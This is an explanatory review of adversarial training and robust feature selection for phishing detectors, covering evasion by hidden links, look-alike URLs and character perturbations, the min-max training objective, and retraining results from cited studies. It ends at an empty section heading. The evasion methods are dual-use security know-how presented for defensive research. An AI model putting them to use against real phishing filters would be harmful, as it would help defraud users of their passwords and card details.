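# Adversarial training and robust feature selection for phishing detectors

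## Phishing detectors and how attackers evade them

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker impersonates someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a mail provider, to obtain passwords, card numbers or other private information. It typically starts with an email or text message that links to a web page copying the real organisation's login form. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of these attacks, counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the previous quarter (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

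A phishing detector classifies web pages, web addresses (URLs) or emails as phishing or legitimate, so that a browser or mail system can block the phishing ones or warn the user. The simplest detector is a blocklist of addresses already confirmed as phishing. Blocklists rarely block a legitimate site, but they miss phishing sites that nobody has reported yet. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, cite an estimate that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before blocklists include it.

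Browsers and mail filters therefore add a classifier, a statistical model that developers train on thousands of examples with known labels. A classifier can catch a phishing page on the day the page appears, but an attacker can fool it by altering the page until the classifier labels it legitimate, without stopping the page from collecting passwords.

### What a detector takes in

The URL takes the least work to check, because a detector can examine it without opening the page. Phishing URLs tend to be long, to have many subdomains, or to use an IP address instead of a domain name. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) compute 35 properties from the URL, some of which need outside lookups, such as the domain's age and its DNS record.

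The same study uses another 22 properties from the page's HTML, the source code from which a browser builds what the user sees. These include the presence of a login form, hidden buttons and frames, and the ratio of internal to external links. The ratio is useful because phishers seldom build a whole website. They copy one page of a bank's site and leave most of its links pointing to the real bank.

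Other detectors work on a screenshot of the page. Many compare it with stored pictures of well-known brands and treat a page as an impersonation if, for example, it looks like a certain bank's but sits at a different address. Others feed the screenshot directly to a neural network. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes one by Liu and Lee that scores only the part of the screenshot where security indicators appear.

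*MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) lists six sources of information that researchers commonly use to detect phishing emails: the body text, the URLs inside it, attachments, the message headers, the HTML, and the reputation of the domains involved. A detector may count words such as "urgent" or "verify" in the text. The headers record the route a message took and the results of SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards for checking a sender's identity. DMARC tests whether the domain in the visible author address matches one that SPF or DKIM has authenticated (*A Gmail-Based Phishing Detection Prototype for Nigerian Fintech Emails*, 2026).

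### From features to a verdict

Most classifiers cannot work on a web page as it stands. A program called a feature extractor first turns the page into a fixed list of numbers, the features: URL length 52, login form present 1, share of links leading elsewhere 0.9, and so on. Apruzzese and colleagues write the whole pipeline as

$$x \rightarrow F_x \rightarrow M(F_x) = y_x$$

where $x$ is the website, $F_x$ its list of features, $M$ the trained model and $y_x$ the verdict.

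Inside $M$ there is usually a score. In logistic regression, one of the plainest models, each feature $f_i$ has a weight $w_i$ that training has set, and the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_n f_n)}}$$

a number between 0 and 1, with $b$ a constant. The verdict is "phishing" if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. A random forest gets its score from the votes of many decision trees. Neural networks can start from raw characters or pixels and build their own internal features, which makes it harder to find out what they depend on. In every case the threshold is a choice that the operator makes: a lower one catches more phishing and also flags more innocent pages.

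Pourmohamad and colleagues studied the source code of Google's Chrome browser across versions from 2019 to 2023. They found that Chrome downloads two models, one for a page's content (URL, structure and wording) and one for its appearance, with a threshold for each. If either score passes its threshold, Chrome shows a warning and reports the page to Google's servers, which determine whether it goes on the shared blocklist. Google also describes a newer step for suspected tech-support scams, in which a language model on the user's device extracts signals such as the page's apparent intent, and its Safe Browsing service then gives the final verdict.

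### A login page with invisible links

A fake login page might have 20 links, 18 to the real bank and 2 to the attacker's own site, so that its share of outside links is 0.9. If a logistic regression gives that feature a weight of 4 and the whole sum in the exponent comes to 1.0, the score is 0.73, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the page.

Now the attacker adds 16 links to pages on their own site, coded so that the browser does not display them. Visitors see the same form, which still sends their passwords to the same place. But the share of outside links is now 18 out of 36, or 0.5. This lowers the sum by 1.6 and the score to 0.35, so the detector classifies the page as legitimate.

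The numbers are invented, but Apruzzese and colleagues work through the same change on a real phishing page from 2022. They stress that the attacker may fail, since the other features may keep the score high. A *perturbation* is a change like this one, which leaves the page working as phishing but may alter the detector's verdict. *Evasion* is using a perturbation to get a phishing item past an already trained detector.

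Panum, Hageman and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation for why this works in *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection*. A phishing attack has to be cheap to repeat, impersonate someone, and get the recipient to act. If a detector relies on any other property, such as the ratio of links, the attacker can change that property without spoiling the attack. A page's appearance is much more central to the fraud, but a detector can still measure it badly. When Panum and colleagues shifted the colours of popular websites by amounts too small for a person to notice, a published similarity measure based on file compression fell by about 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

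Phishers also hide content in real attacks. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) inspected 386 phishing emails that French users reported in 2024. They found invisible passages of ordinary prose, some from news articles or Wikipedia, in 15.3% of the emails. In 47%, the message was inside an image, which leaves a text classifier little to analyze. The researchers hypothesize that the hidden prose is meant to mislead classifiers, and it is hard to think of another use for it.

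### Changing the page or changing the numbers

An experimenter can test a detector by rewriting actual pages or by editing only the lists of numbers, called features, that describe them. Researchers call the real page, URL or email the *problem space* and the list of numbers the *feature space*. Editing the numbers is much easier, and many public datasets contain nothing else. But there may be no page that would produce the altered list. Pierazzi and colleagues, whose work Apruzzese and colleagues take as their starting point, called this the inverse mapping problem. A perturbed list that some working page, URL or email would produce is a *realisable example*.

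*SpacePhish* refines the distinction by classifying perturbations by where they enter the pipeline. Suppose a phishing URL is 40 characters long. Any phisher can replace it with a 20-character URL, which is a change in what the study calls the website space. An attacker who has broken into the detector could instead leave the URL alone and make the feature extractor report 20. This is a change in the preprocessing space, and the reported features must still pass any checks that they are consistent with each other. An attacker with deeper access could overwrite the features just before they reach the model, in the machine-learning space, where the length could even be set to 0, which no URL has. The pipeline also has an output space, but rewriting the verdict there is no longer an attack on the model. Attacks become much harder once the change has to happen inside the detector.

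Contrary to Pierazzi and colleagues, *SpacePhish* concludes from this that older experiments that altered only feature values are valid if the attacker is assumed to have write access to the detector. An attacker could have such access on a compromised computer that runs an open-source detector, for example. The argument is logically sound, but it is less convincing as a defence of those experiments because it depends on an attacker whom *SpacePhish* itself calls very unlikely in phishing.

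One study found that an attack's success depends heavily on where the attacker makes changes. It tested 18 kinds of detector (two datasets, three algorithms, three sets of features) against 12 attacks each, and repeated everything 50 times on fresh random splits of the data. The attacks that took the least effort changed only the URL and the links, and required no knowledge of the model. On the DeltaPhish dataset, they cut the share of phishing pages that a logistic regression caught from 86% to 36%, while a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo dataset, the random forest showed no statistically significant drop. Overwriting the feature values just before they reached the model defeated most of the detectors that used all 57 features.

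The researchers also predicted how page edits would change the features and applied those changes directly to the feature values. The damage to the detector sometimes closely matched that of the real page edits, but not always. An experiment in feature space can therefore replace one on real pages if it only allows feature changes that a page edit could produce. Otherwise, it is likely to exaggerate the danger.

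The framework is still used in recent work such as *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026), which tests a new HTML-based detector with it. The paper leaves out detectors that compare a page with pictures of known brands, because HTML edits that preserve the page's look hardly affect them. Researchers have also built on the idea. *PhishLang* (2024) draws on 16 finer HTML manipulations that preserve a page's look and function. In *Multi-SpacePhish* (2022), Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti combined changes to the page with changes to the numbers and drove one detection rate from 0.95 to 0.

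Evasion studies also make assumptions about how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the features, the model and its training data. A black-box attacker knows none of these, but many studies let them submit pages and see the verdicts. Apruzzese and colleagues place the ordinary phisher between these two, with a rough idea of some of the features from published research but no chance to test a page against the detector first.

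An attacker who doesn't know how a detector works can make phishing pages easier to catch. On DeltaPhish, a random forest that used only the URL caught 56% of the unmodified phishing pages and about 84% after the attacker changed their URLs, because the guessed changes made the pages look more suspicious.

### Four measures

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 phishing pages and 9,000 legitimate ones. It catches 950 of the phishing pages and wrongly flags 90 of the legitimate ones.

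*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed items that the detector classifies correctly, here (950 + 8,910) / 10,000, or 98.6%. The *detection rate* is the share of phishing items it catches, here 95%, and the *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate items it flags, here 1%. If attackers perturb all 1,000 phishing pages and the detector catches only 600, the detection rate on perturbed items is 60%. The *attack success rate*, the share of attacked phishing items classified as legitimate, is 40%.

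A bad detector can have high clean accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. The *SpacePhish* study's version of DeltaPhish has 5,511 legitimate pages and 1,012 phishing pages, so a program that called every page legitimate would be 84% accurate. The detection rate avoids this problem, but it means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a looser threshold can raise both. Even a tiny false positive rate matters because nearly all the pages people visit are legitimate. At a rate of 0.1%, a million legitimate pages would produce 1,000 false warnings.

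The attack success rate depends on which items the experimenter chooses to attack, so two studies can report different rates for equally strong attacks. In the example, 50 of the 1,000 pages evaded the detector before any attack. If the experimenter attacks only the 950 pages that the detector caught, and 350 of those get through, the rate is 37%. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly build their attacks on 100 phishing pages that their best detector already catches.

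Good results on clean test data are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the open web. The best random forest in *SpacePhish* caught 97% of the phishing pages in DeltaPhish with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Pourmohamad and colleagues measured a detection rate of only 14% for Chrome's own classifier on phishing websites. The two systems and samples differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason to check what sample any detection rate was measured on.

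### Three families of defence

*PHISHREV+* (2026) points out that a trained classifier's boundary between phishing and legitimate content stays fixed until someone retrains the model, while attackers keep adapting. Defenders can intervene at different points in the pipeline, and the page with the invisible links illustrates how each intervention is meant to work.

One family of defenses changes the training data. In *adversarial training*, the developer modifies known phishing pages as an attacker might, labels the results as phishing, and trains the classifier on them along with the ordinary data. For example, the developer could add copies of fake login pages with many hidden links, so that the model relies less on a normal-looking balance of links.

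Another family of defences changes the features. The share of outside links is a *low-cost feature*, meaning an attacker can change its value with little time, money or effort. The developer can drop it and rely on features that are hard to fake, such as the age of the domain, which a phisher can increase only by buying a domain and waiting or by taking over an old one. Or the developer can keep the feature and clean the page before computing it, which is called *normalisation*. If the extractor discards everything the browser would not display, the 16 extra links are removed and the share of outside links returns to 0.9.

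The last family of defenses constrains the phishing score without changing the data or the features. A *monotonic classifier* limits the direction in which the score can move when a feature changes. For example, it may require that the score never fall as the number of links to the site's own pages rises. An attacker then can't lower the score by adding such links, whether visible or hidden.

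## How adversarial training works on pages, URLs and emails

Adversarial training came to phishing detection from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The goal in both fields is a classifier that still gives the right label after an attacker has made the most damaging change available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a formula. Phishing researchers seldom solve it directly. They use methods that need less computation, and the formula shows what those methods leave out.

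### The worst allowed change

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an item as the model receives it, for example the feature list of a web page, and $y$ is its true label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of amounts to add to the features, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is. It is near zero when the model confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives the wrong one. The parameters $\theta$ are the values that training can adjust, such as the weights.

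For each item, the "max" finds the allowed change that raises the model's loss the most. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over items drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the population of pages the detector will classify. The "min" picks the $\theta$ with the lowest average. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max". Mądry and colleagues describe the inner problem as attacking the model and the outer one as training it.

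If the loss is close to zero for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model. The guarantee covers only those attacks, so the developer's choice of $\mathcal{S}$ matters a lot. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$, assuming the picture still looks the same. Phishing has no such obvious choice, because adding a thousand hidden links to a page changes the feature values enormously without the victim seeing it, while changing a single character of the domain name may send the victim to somebody else's website.

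The set $\mathcal{S}$ also has to differ between the two classes. Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Importance Guided Attack* that an attacker only cares about getting phishing pages misclassified. For a legitimate page, $\mathcal{S}$ therefore contains only "no change", and the "max" drops out.

Nobody can try every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues approximate the worst one with projected gradient descent, which repeats a small step:

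$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest point in $\mathcal{S}$ if the step leaves that set. The model then trains on the perturbed item in place of the original. Each update changes the model, so the attack has to run again on the next batch. This takes a lot of compute, but the model always trains against an attack on its current version.

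For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were very close together. This is good evidence that the procedure gets near the true maximum for images, whose pixels can take almost any value. It is weaker evidence for features such as "has a login form", which can only be 0 or 1.

### Augmenting once

One-off augmentation is much simpler. The developer trains an ordinary detector, adds perturbed copies of some phishing items to the training data, and retrains once.

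In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) applied adversarial training to three small neural networks that read emails one character at a time. They altered up to 20% of the characters in 40% of the phishing emails in their training set, and added the altered emails to the set alongside the originals. They then tested the retrained networks on clean emails and on emails with up to 10% of the characters altered. Gressel and colleagues made a perturbed copy of each of the 146,905 phishing pages in their training data. For URL detection, two groups trained a text generator on phishing URLs and added its output to their training data, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020).

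Most phishing papers use "adversarial training" to mean augmentation. It works with any kind of classifier, and the developer only has to train twice. However, it replaces the "max" over $\mathcal{S}$ with a few perturbations that the developer chose in advance to fool the original model, not the retrained one. Another survey, *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), similarly contrasts augmentation, which gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack, with the min-max version, which is meant to resist a whole class of attacks.

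Researchers do use the min-max version on some neural networks. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) trained three of them with Mądry's procedure on a dataset of phishing and legitimate URLs. Two recent email classifiers use a simpler version, which attacks the model with a single gradient step during training, and also augment the data with misspelt emails. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025) and *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) both start from DistilBERT, a compact language model.

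### One round of retraining

A detector with two features is enough to show a full round of adversarial training. Let $a = 1$ if the page's form sends what the visitor types to another domain, and $b = 1$ if the page has few internal links. The detector computes $s = 2a + 2b - 3$ and flags the page if $s$ is above 0. A typical phishing page has both properties, so it scores 1 and the detector flags it.

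The developer first chooses phishing items from the training data, which must be kept separate from the test data. Phishers send many variants of one message, so the same template could appear in both sets and inflate the results. To prevent this, Ismail and colleagues grouped emails by subject and opening characters and put each whole group on one side of the split. A perturbed copy is another variant, so it should stay on the same side as its original.

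Next comes the perturbation. The attacker adds internal links, which changes $b$ from 1 to 0, and the score drops to −1.

The altered copy keeps the label "phishing", because the page still sends passwords to the attacker. The label is only correct if the attack still works after the alteration, so researchers limit how much they change. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) describes two such limits, a cap on the number of single-character edits and a rule that protects common words. A cap can still be too loose. Chiper and Ionescu's networks read at most 1,500 characters of an email, and the 20% cap used for training allows up to 300 of those to be wrong, which is enough that few people would trust the message.

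Then the developer mixes the copies into the training data, and the ratio can determine which pages the detector misclassifies. For example, a legitimate shop may have plenty of internal links and a payment form that sends card details to an outside payment company. Its features are (1, 0), the same as the perturbed phishing page's, so the detector has to classify both the same way. If the training data contain 100 such shops and the developer adds 40 perturbed copies, the model makes fewer errors by classifying (1, 0) as legitimate, and gets the 40 copies wrong. If the developer adds 300 copies, the model makes fewer errors by flagging (1, 0), and gets the 100 shops wrong.

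Published ratios of perturbed to clean training emails vary widely. Sajad adds character noise to 30% of the training emails. Ismail and colleagues add it to about a quarter of the phishing emails and a twelfth of the legitimate ones. Including some legitimate emails makes sense, since a model that saw misspellings only in phishing might learn to flag every typo. When Ismail and colleagues train on emails perturbed by their gradient attack, the total loss is $L_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}$, so errors on perturbed emails count half as much as errors on clean ones.

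With enough copies in the mix, retraining the two-feature detector could give $s = 4a - 2$.

| Page | $(a, b)$ | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing page as first built | (1, 1) | 1, flagged | 2, flagged |
| The same page with internal links added | (1, 0) | −1, missed | 2, flagged |
| Legitimate shop with an outside payment form | (1, 0) | −1, correct | 2, false alarm |
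| Phishing page that receives the form on its own domain | (0, 1) | −1, missed | −2, missed |

After training, the new model ignores $b$, the number of internal links, and the developer didn't have to know beforehand that this feature was unreliable. But the shop now triggers a false alarm. No choice of weights can prevent this as long as the detector has to catch the perturbed page, because the shop and that page have identical features. This overlap accounts for all the lost accuracy in this small example. The developer would need another feature, such as the age of the domain, to tell the shop from the phishing page.

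The round ends with a new attack on the new model. Testing the model on the old copies would prove little, because it has just trained on copies like them. A new attacker would notice that the detector's decision now depends on $a$ and would send the form data to the phishing page's own domain, which gives a score of −2. The original detector missed that page too, so the round has fixed one weakness and left another untested. The developer could run a second round on copies with $a = 0$. But a phishing page at (0, 0) would have the same feature values as most legitimate pages, so no training method can produce a detector that uses only these two features and withstands both changes.

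Ismail and colleagues wrote twelve transformations that preserve an email's meaning. Their test applies all of them to phishing emails that the current model catches, and it fails if any transformed email evades the model. Covering a new kind of attack requires adding one function. Because the test always starts from emails the current model catches, developers can repeat it after every retraining. Unlike an attacker with a search program, the test doesn't look for the model's particular weaknesses.

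### Finding the perturbation

How a developer finds perturbations depends on what the model is and how much computing they can afford.

In a neural network that reads text, the gradient is available, but a word is not a number that one can nudge. The network first splits the text into words and fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The fast gradient method, which both DistilBERT classifiers use, perturbs the embeddings. Ismail and colleagues give the formula as

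$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_e L_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \nabla_e L_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the email. Dividing by the gradient's length makes the perturbation exactly 0.01 long, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. This is one step of an attack like Mądry's, so it costs little.

The shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word, so nobody could send the perturbed email, but training on it makes the model less sensitive to small shifts in meaning. These shifts can't imitate a misspelling. If a phisher writes "log1n", the network splits it into different fragments from those of "login", and the embeddings change completely. Sajad therefore adds character noise before the text is split and applies the gradient step afterwards, so that the two cover different weaknesses.

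Query-based search works without access to the model's internals. The attacking program submits a modified item and uses the resulting verdict or score to choose the next modification. Chiper and Ionescu used one such program, DeepWordBug, which swaps, substitutes, deletes and inserts characters to try to turn a "phishing" verdict into "clean" with as few changes as possible.

Simonetto and colleagues used an evolutionary search on feature lists. It keeps a population of 200 candidates per item and produces 100 new ones in each of 100 generations. It favours candidates that fool the model, stay close to the original and break no rule about which feature values can occur together. That takes 10,000 model calls per item, or about 1.5 billion for a training set with as many phishing pages as Gressel's. On one of their URL models, the search took about 55 times as long as the simplest gradient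 attack. They saved up to four fifths of the time by running gradient attacks first and then the search only on the remaining items.

Altering training examples by fixed rules takes the least computation. Sajad's program alters about 10% of the characters in each selected email through random insertions, deletions and substitutions, favoring look-alikes such as a zero for an "o". He classes this as data augmentation, not an attack, because the changes aren't chosen to raise the model's loss.

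Random noise trains the model on an average perturbation, whereas the min-max objective trains it on the worst one. If a detector catches 19 out of 20 rewordings of an email, a test that picks among them at random would report a detection rate of 95%, but an attacker who can try all 20 will always find the one that gets through.

### Detectors without gradients

Many phishing detectors are random forests or other collections of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. A tree compares features with thresholds, for example whether the URL is longer than 54 characters. If the URL grows from 40 to 41 characters, the score stays the same, but it may jump between 54 and 55. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the features.

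Query-based search and fixed rules work on trees without adjustment. The developer can also train a neural network on the same data, attack it with gradients, and keep the perturbed items that also fool the forest. Examples made against one model tend to fool others, and Simonetto and colleagues test attacks that rely on this.

Gressel and colleagues' attack requires the training data and the list of features, but not gradients, queries or the model itself. Their detectors used 52 features from the URL and HTML of each page. The attack ranks these by how well each one separates phishing from legitimate pages, and the top eight account for nearly 70% of the total importance. It then compares the average phishing page with the average legitimate one to find whether raising or lowering each feature would make a phishing page look more legitimate. Legitimate pages have more links and images,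 for instance, and fewer digits in their URLs.

The program scales every feature so that 0 is the smallest value in the training data and 1 the largest. It then moves each of the $n$ most important features in the chosen direction by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_j x_j$$

where the sum runs over all the page's scaled features and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the attack. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $n = 8$, a page whose scaled features add up to 12 has each of the eight moved by 0.075, or 7.5% of the range in the training data.

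With those settings, the share of phishing pages caught fell from 97.7% to 43.4% for a random forest, from 96.6% to 59.9% for a single decision tree, and from 95.0% to 16.5% for a neural network. The drop was smaller for the tree-based models than for the neural network, but the attack still works on them, and a developer can add its output to the training data.

These are results in feature space, however, and not on real pages.

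### Edits that move several features

The range of a feature depends on the most extreme page in the training data, so 7.5% of that range can be very large. On average, the attack added 451 links, 170 scripts and 383,196 words to a page. Gressel and colleagues at first argued that the added words were not a problem, because a phisher could hide them in the source code. In a later version of the paper, they tried to build the pages. Some grew to gigabytes, and they stopped adding text because they judged it neither practical nor realistic.

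Features also depend on one another, which is a harder problem than size. The 52 features include the number of digits in the URL, the number of letters, and the total of the two. A URL with 24 letters and 10 digits has a total of 34. Of these three features, only the digit count is among the eight most important, so an attack on those eight might cut the digits to 4 and leave the letters at 24 and the total at 34. No URL can have those values, because 24 letters and 4 digits make 28.

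An actual edit to a URL or page changes all the dependent features at once. Removing six digits from a URL also shortens it and changes its ratio of letters to digits. These side effects can work against the attacker. The attack requires more occurrences of "www", as on legitimate pages, and fewer consonants, but every "www" adds three consonants. Gressel and colleagues found that adding images to a page also increased the amount of text.

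To test the attack on real pages, they restricted it to eight HTML features that a program can raise by adding elements. They removed nothing, since that could break the page, and left the URL unchanged. Their program added the required elements to the HTML and then ran the feature extractor again, so the new feature list included every side effect of the additions. They opened 100 of the pages in a browser and checked that each loaded properly and looked the same as before.

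On average, 13% of the phishing pages that a detector had caught got past it after the attack. The figure was 24% for the decision tree, 11% for the random forest and 1.4% for logistic regression. On another research group's phishing dataset, which contained only feature values, the same method had succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the datasets differ and the attack on real pages had far fewer features to work with. Gressel and colleagues think better engineering would improve the result. Even so, a developer who had trained only on altered feature values would have prepared for a much stronger attack than the researchers' program could carry out on real pages.

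Simonetto and colleagues formalise what makes an example realisable. For any real object $z$, the feature list $\varphi(z)$ that the extractor computes obeys certain constraints. The attacker cannot change some features. Others have a minimum and maximum, must be whole numbers, or have a fixed relation to other features. Their attacks penalise a perturbation for each constraint it violates, and a repair step recalculates any feature that must equal a formula of other features. In the URL example, the repair would change the total from 34 to 28.

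An example must meet the constraints to be realisable, but this is not enough, because the list of constraints may be incomplete. For instance, it is hard to write an equation for how much text comes with an image. Developers who have the actual page, and not just its feature values, can avoid this problem by editing the page and extracting the features again.

Unrealisable examples can still be useful for training. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains every realisable perturbation along with many impossible ones, the worst loss over $\mathcal{S}$ is at least as high as the worst loss over the realisable ones, so a model that resists everything in $\mathcal{S}$ also resists all the real attacks. The model may lose accuracy by defending against pages that cannot exist. Simonetto and colleagues found that training on unconstrained examples made their URL models more robust to attacks that obeyed the constraints.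 The argument fails if $\mathcal{S}$ is too small to contain the real edits. For example, letting each feature move by 1% of its range does not prepare the model for a page with several hundred extra links.

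## Results of retraining URL detectors

Retraining URL detectors on altered URLs has produced very different results. In one large experiment the retrained detectors missed nearly as many attacks as they had before retraining, while in another some detectors caught five times as many as before. The gain seems to depend mostly on how closely the test URLs resemble those added to the training data.

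### Imitations of well-known brands

Sabir, Babar and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors*, wrote a program that turns an organisation's real web address into look-alikes. They started from 27,467 legitimate URLs of pages with forms, taken from the websites of the 100 brands that phishers impersonate most, including Netflix and PayPal. The program can alter the domain by misspelling the brand's name or attaching another word to it. It can also combine a look-alike domain with changes to the path, the part of the URL after the domain, or replace the top-level domain, such as ".com", with one that phishers often use.

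The program starts from a legitimate address, whereas most evasion experiments start from a phishing item that the detector already catches. It outputs a list of addresses that a phisher could register. The researchers label them all as phishing, although nobody has built a page at any of them.

Of the 34,441 host names that the program produced, 87% were available to register, at a median price of $11.99 a year. This availability and low price matter for any feature that relies on the domain name itself. Sabir and colleagues also report that 63.94% of the names already taken "were used for malicious purposes". This overstates their data, because about 17 of those 64 percentage points are names that the brand or a brand-protection company had registered, presumably to keep them away from phishers, and some of the others were for sale.

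The study has two versions, and their numbers differ. The retraining results below come from the first, which tested 41 detectors. The revised version tested 50 and used different settings.

### Retraining on 30,000 imitations

The 41 detectors in the first version included 35 standard classifiers, such as random forests and logistic regression, each using one of five feature sets. Some feature sets described the URL's shape, such as its number of digits, while others recorded which words or short character sequences it contained. The other six detectors were neural networks that read the URL directly. The researchers trained all of them on 193,386 URLs, half of them phishing. Clean accuracy averaged 95.2% for the standard classifiers and 97.7% for the neural networks.

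The researchers then tested the detectors on 30,000 imitations of the famous brands. The attack success rate averaged 67% for the standard classifiers and 68% for the neural networks. For comparison, they also tested URLs from DeepPhish, a text generator trained on phishing URLs that had evaded an earlier detector. These evaded the standard classifiers 26% of the time and the neural networks 14% of the time, probably because they look like earlier phishing URLs, which were in the detectors' training data, while the imitations look like legitimate URLs.

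The researchers added the imitations to the training data with the label "phishing" and retrained 36 of the detectors. They left out the five nearest-neighbour models, which classify a URL by the most similar URLs in the training data, because these had the worst clean accuracy. To test the retrained detectors, they used the same program to generate 30,000 new imitations from 107 URLs of organisations that phishers impersonate less often, including Alibaba and Target. The test imitations therefore had the same kinds of change as those in the training data, and only the brands were new.

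Before retraining, the new imitations fooled the detectors about 85% of the time. Retraining lowered this attack success rate only slightly, by 5.71 points on average, to 79.85%. The rate fell for 31 of the 36 detectors and rose for the other five. The largest rise was 14.88 points, for a version of URLNet, a neural network that reads both words and characters. Clean accuracy changed by less than one point for nearly every detector.

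The experiment tested the retrained detectors only on the new brands, so it doesn't show how much retraining helped against fresh imitations of Netflix or PayPal, where one would expect a larger gain.

### Why new brands got through

The researchers attribute this result to the detectors' vocabulary, which favors the brands that phishers imitate. A word-based detector builds a list of words from its training data and ignores any word that is not on the list. Phishers create many URLs that imitate the same few brands, so those names appear often in the phishing half of the data. The names of most legitimate sites appear only a few times and may not make the list. Training on thousands more imitations of the same brands does not add the missing names.

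The researchers compared imitations of Netflix and Wish, a shopping site, on three detectors that had held up relatively well. Before any retraining, the Wish imitations fooled all three more than 94% of the time, while the Netflix imitations fooled two of the three less than 5% of the time.

A more basic limit is that a detector can recognise a misspelt name only if it has the correct one for comparison. If a bank's name never appears in the training data, the detector has no basis for treating a version with one letter changed as more suspicious than the name itself, and retraining on other brands does not help. A developer could generate imitations of many more organisations, or give the detector a list of real addresses to compare each URL with, but either approach protects only the organisations included. Sabir and colleagues recommend models that measure how similar a URL is to legitimate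 ones as well as how it differs from them.

The brand vocabulary also causes false alarms. In the first version, the researchers collected 400 legitimate URLs of popular targets. EXPOSE, one of the neural networks, flagged half of them as phishing, and URLNet flagged a fifth. When most training URLs that contain "netflix" are phishing, the name becomes a sign of phishing. Retraining on thousands of phishing-labelled URLs that imitate the same brands would probably make this worse, and an average accuracy over all kinds of URLs could easily hide the problem.

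### The revised figures

In the revised version, the median detector missed 42.0% of imitations among the standard classifiers and 38.2% among the neural networks, compared with an average of about two thirds before. This time, the researchers tuned the classifiers' settings instead of using the defaults, which may account for part of the change.

The mix of test URLs probably affects the results too. When Sabir and colleagues tested 10,000 URLs of each kind separately, the median detector missed 72% of those with altered domains, 69% of those with altered paths and 52% of those with a new top-level domain. If the main test had contained equal numbers of each, the overall miss rate should have been well above 42%. Among the URLs with altered domains, the median detector missed about 40% of those that added a related word to the brand's name, but more than 90% of those with most kinds of single-character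 change. The same detector will therefore score much better on a test with many added words than on one with many misspellings.

The best-known result of the revised version is a fall in the median Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.92 to 0.02. This coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses, but it also depends on the proportion of each class in the test set. One detector flagged every URL in the attack test and was 99.21% accurate, so roughly 99% of the test URLs must have been phishing. With so few legitimate URLs, even a good detector can get a low coefficient, so the drop alone does not show that the detectors failed completely.

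One nearest-neighbour model in the study used the URL's shape and facts from outside lookups, such as the domain's registration dates and DNS records. It caught 89.0% of the imitations and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the brands' real URLs, compared with 91.7% and 2.6% on ordinary URLs. Its coefficient was only 0.241, but the same two rates would give about 0.87 on a test with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate URLs.

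That model's success may not carry over to real attacks, however. The researchers tested imitations that nobody had registered, so these had no registration date or DNS records, whereas a working phishing site would have both. The model may partly have learned to spot domains that don't exist, especially if many of the phishing sites in its training data had already disappeared when the researchers looked them up. A detector could still use the age of a phisher's new domain, which would usually be only days old.

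The study's pessimistic conclusion about detectors that use only the URL is justified. The detector that did best on ordinary data used many small decision trees and counts of short character sequences. It missed 1.4% of phishing URLs and wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate ones. In the attack test, it missed 39% of the imitations and flagged 47% of the brands' genuine URLs.

### Retraining a detector on browser data

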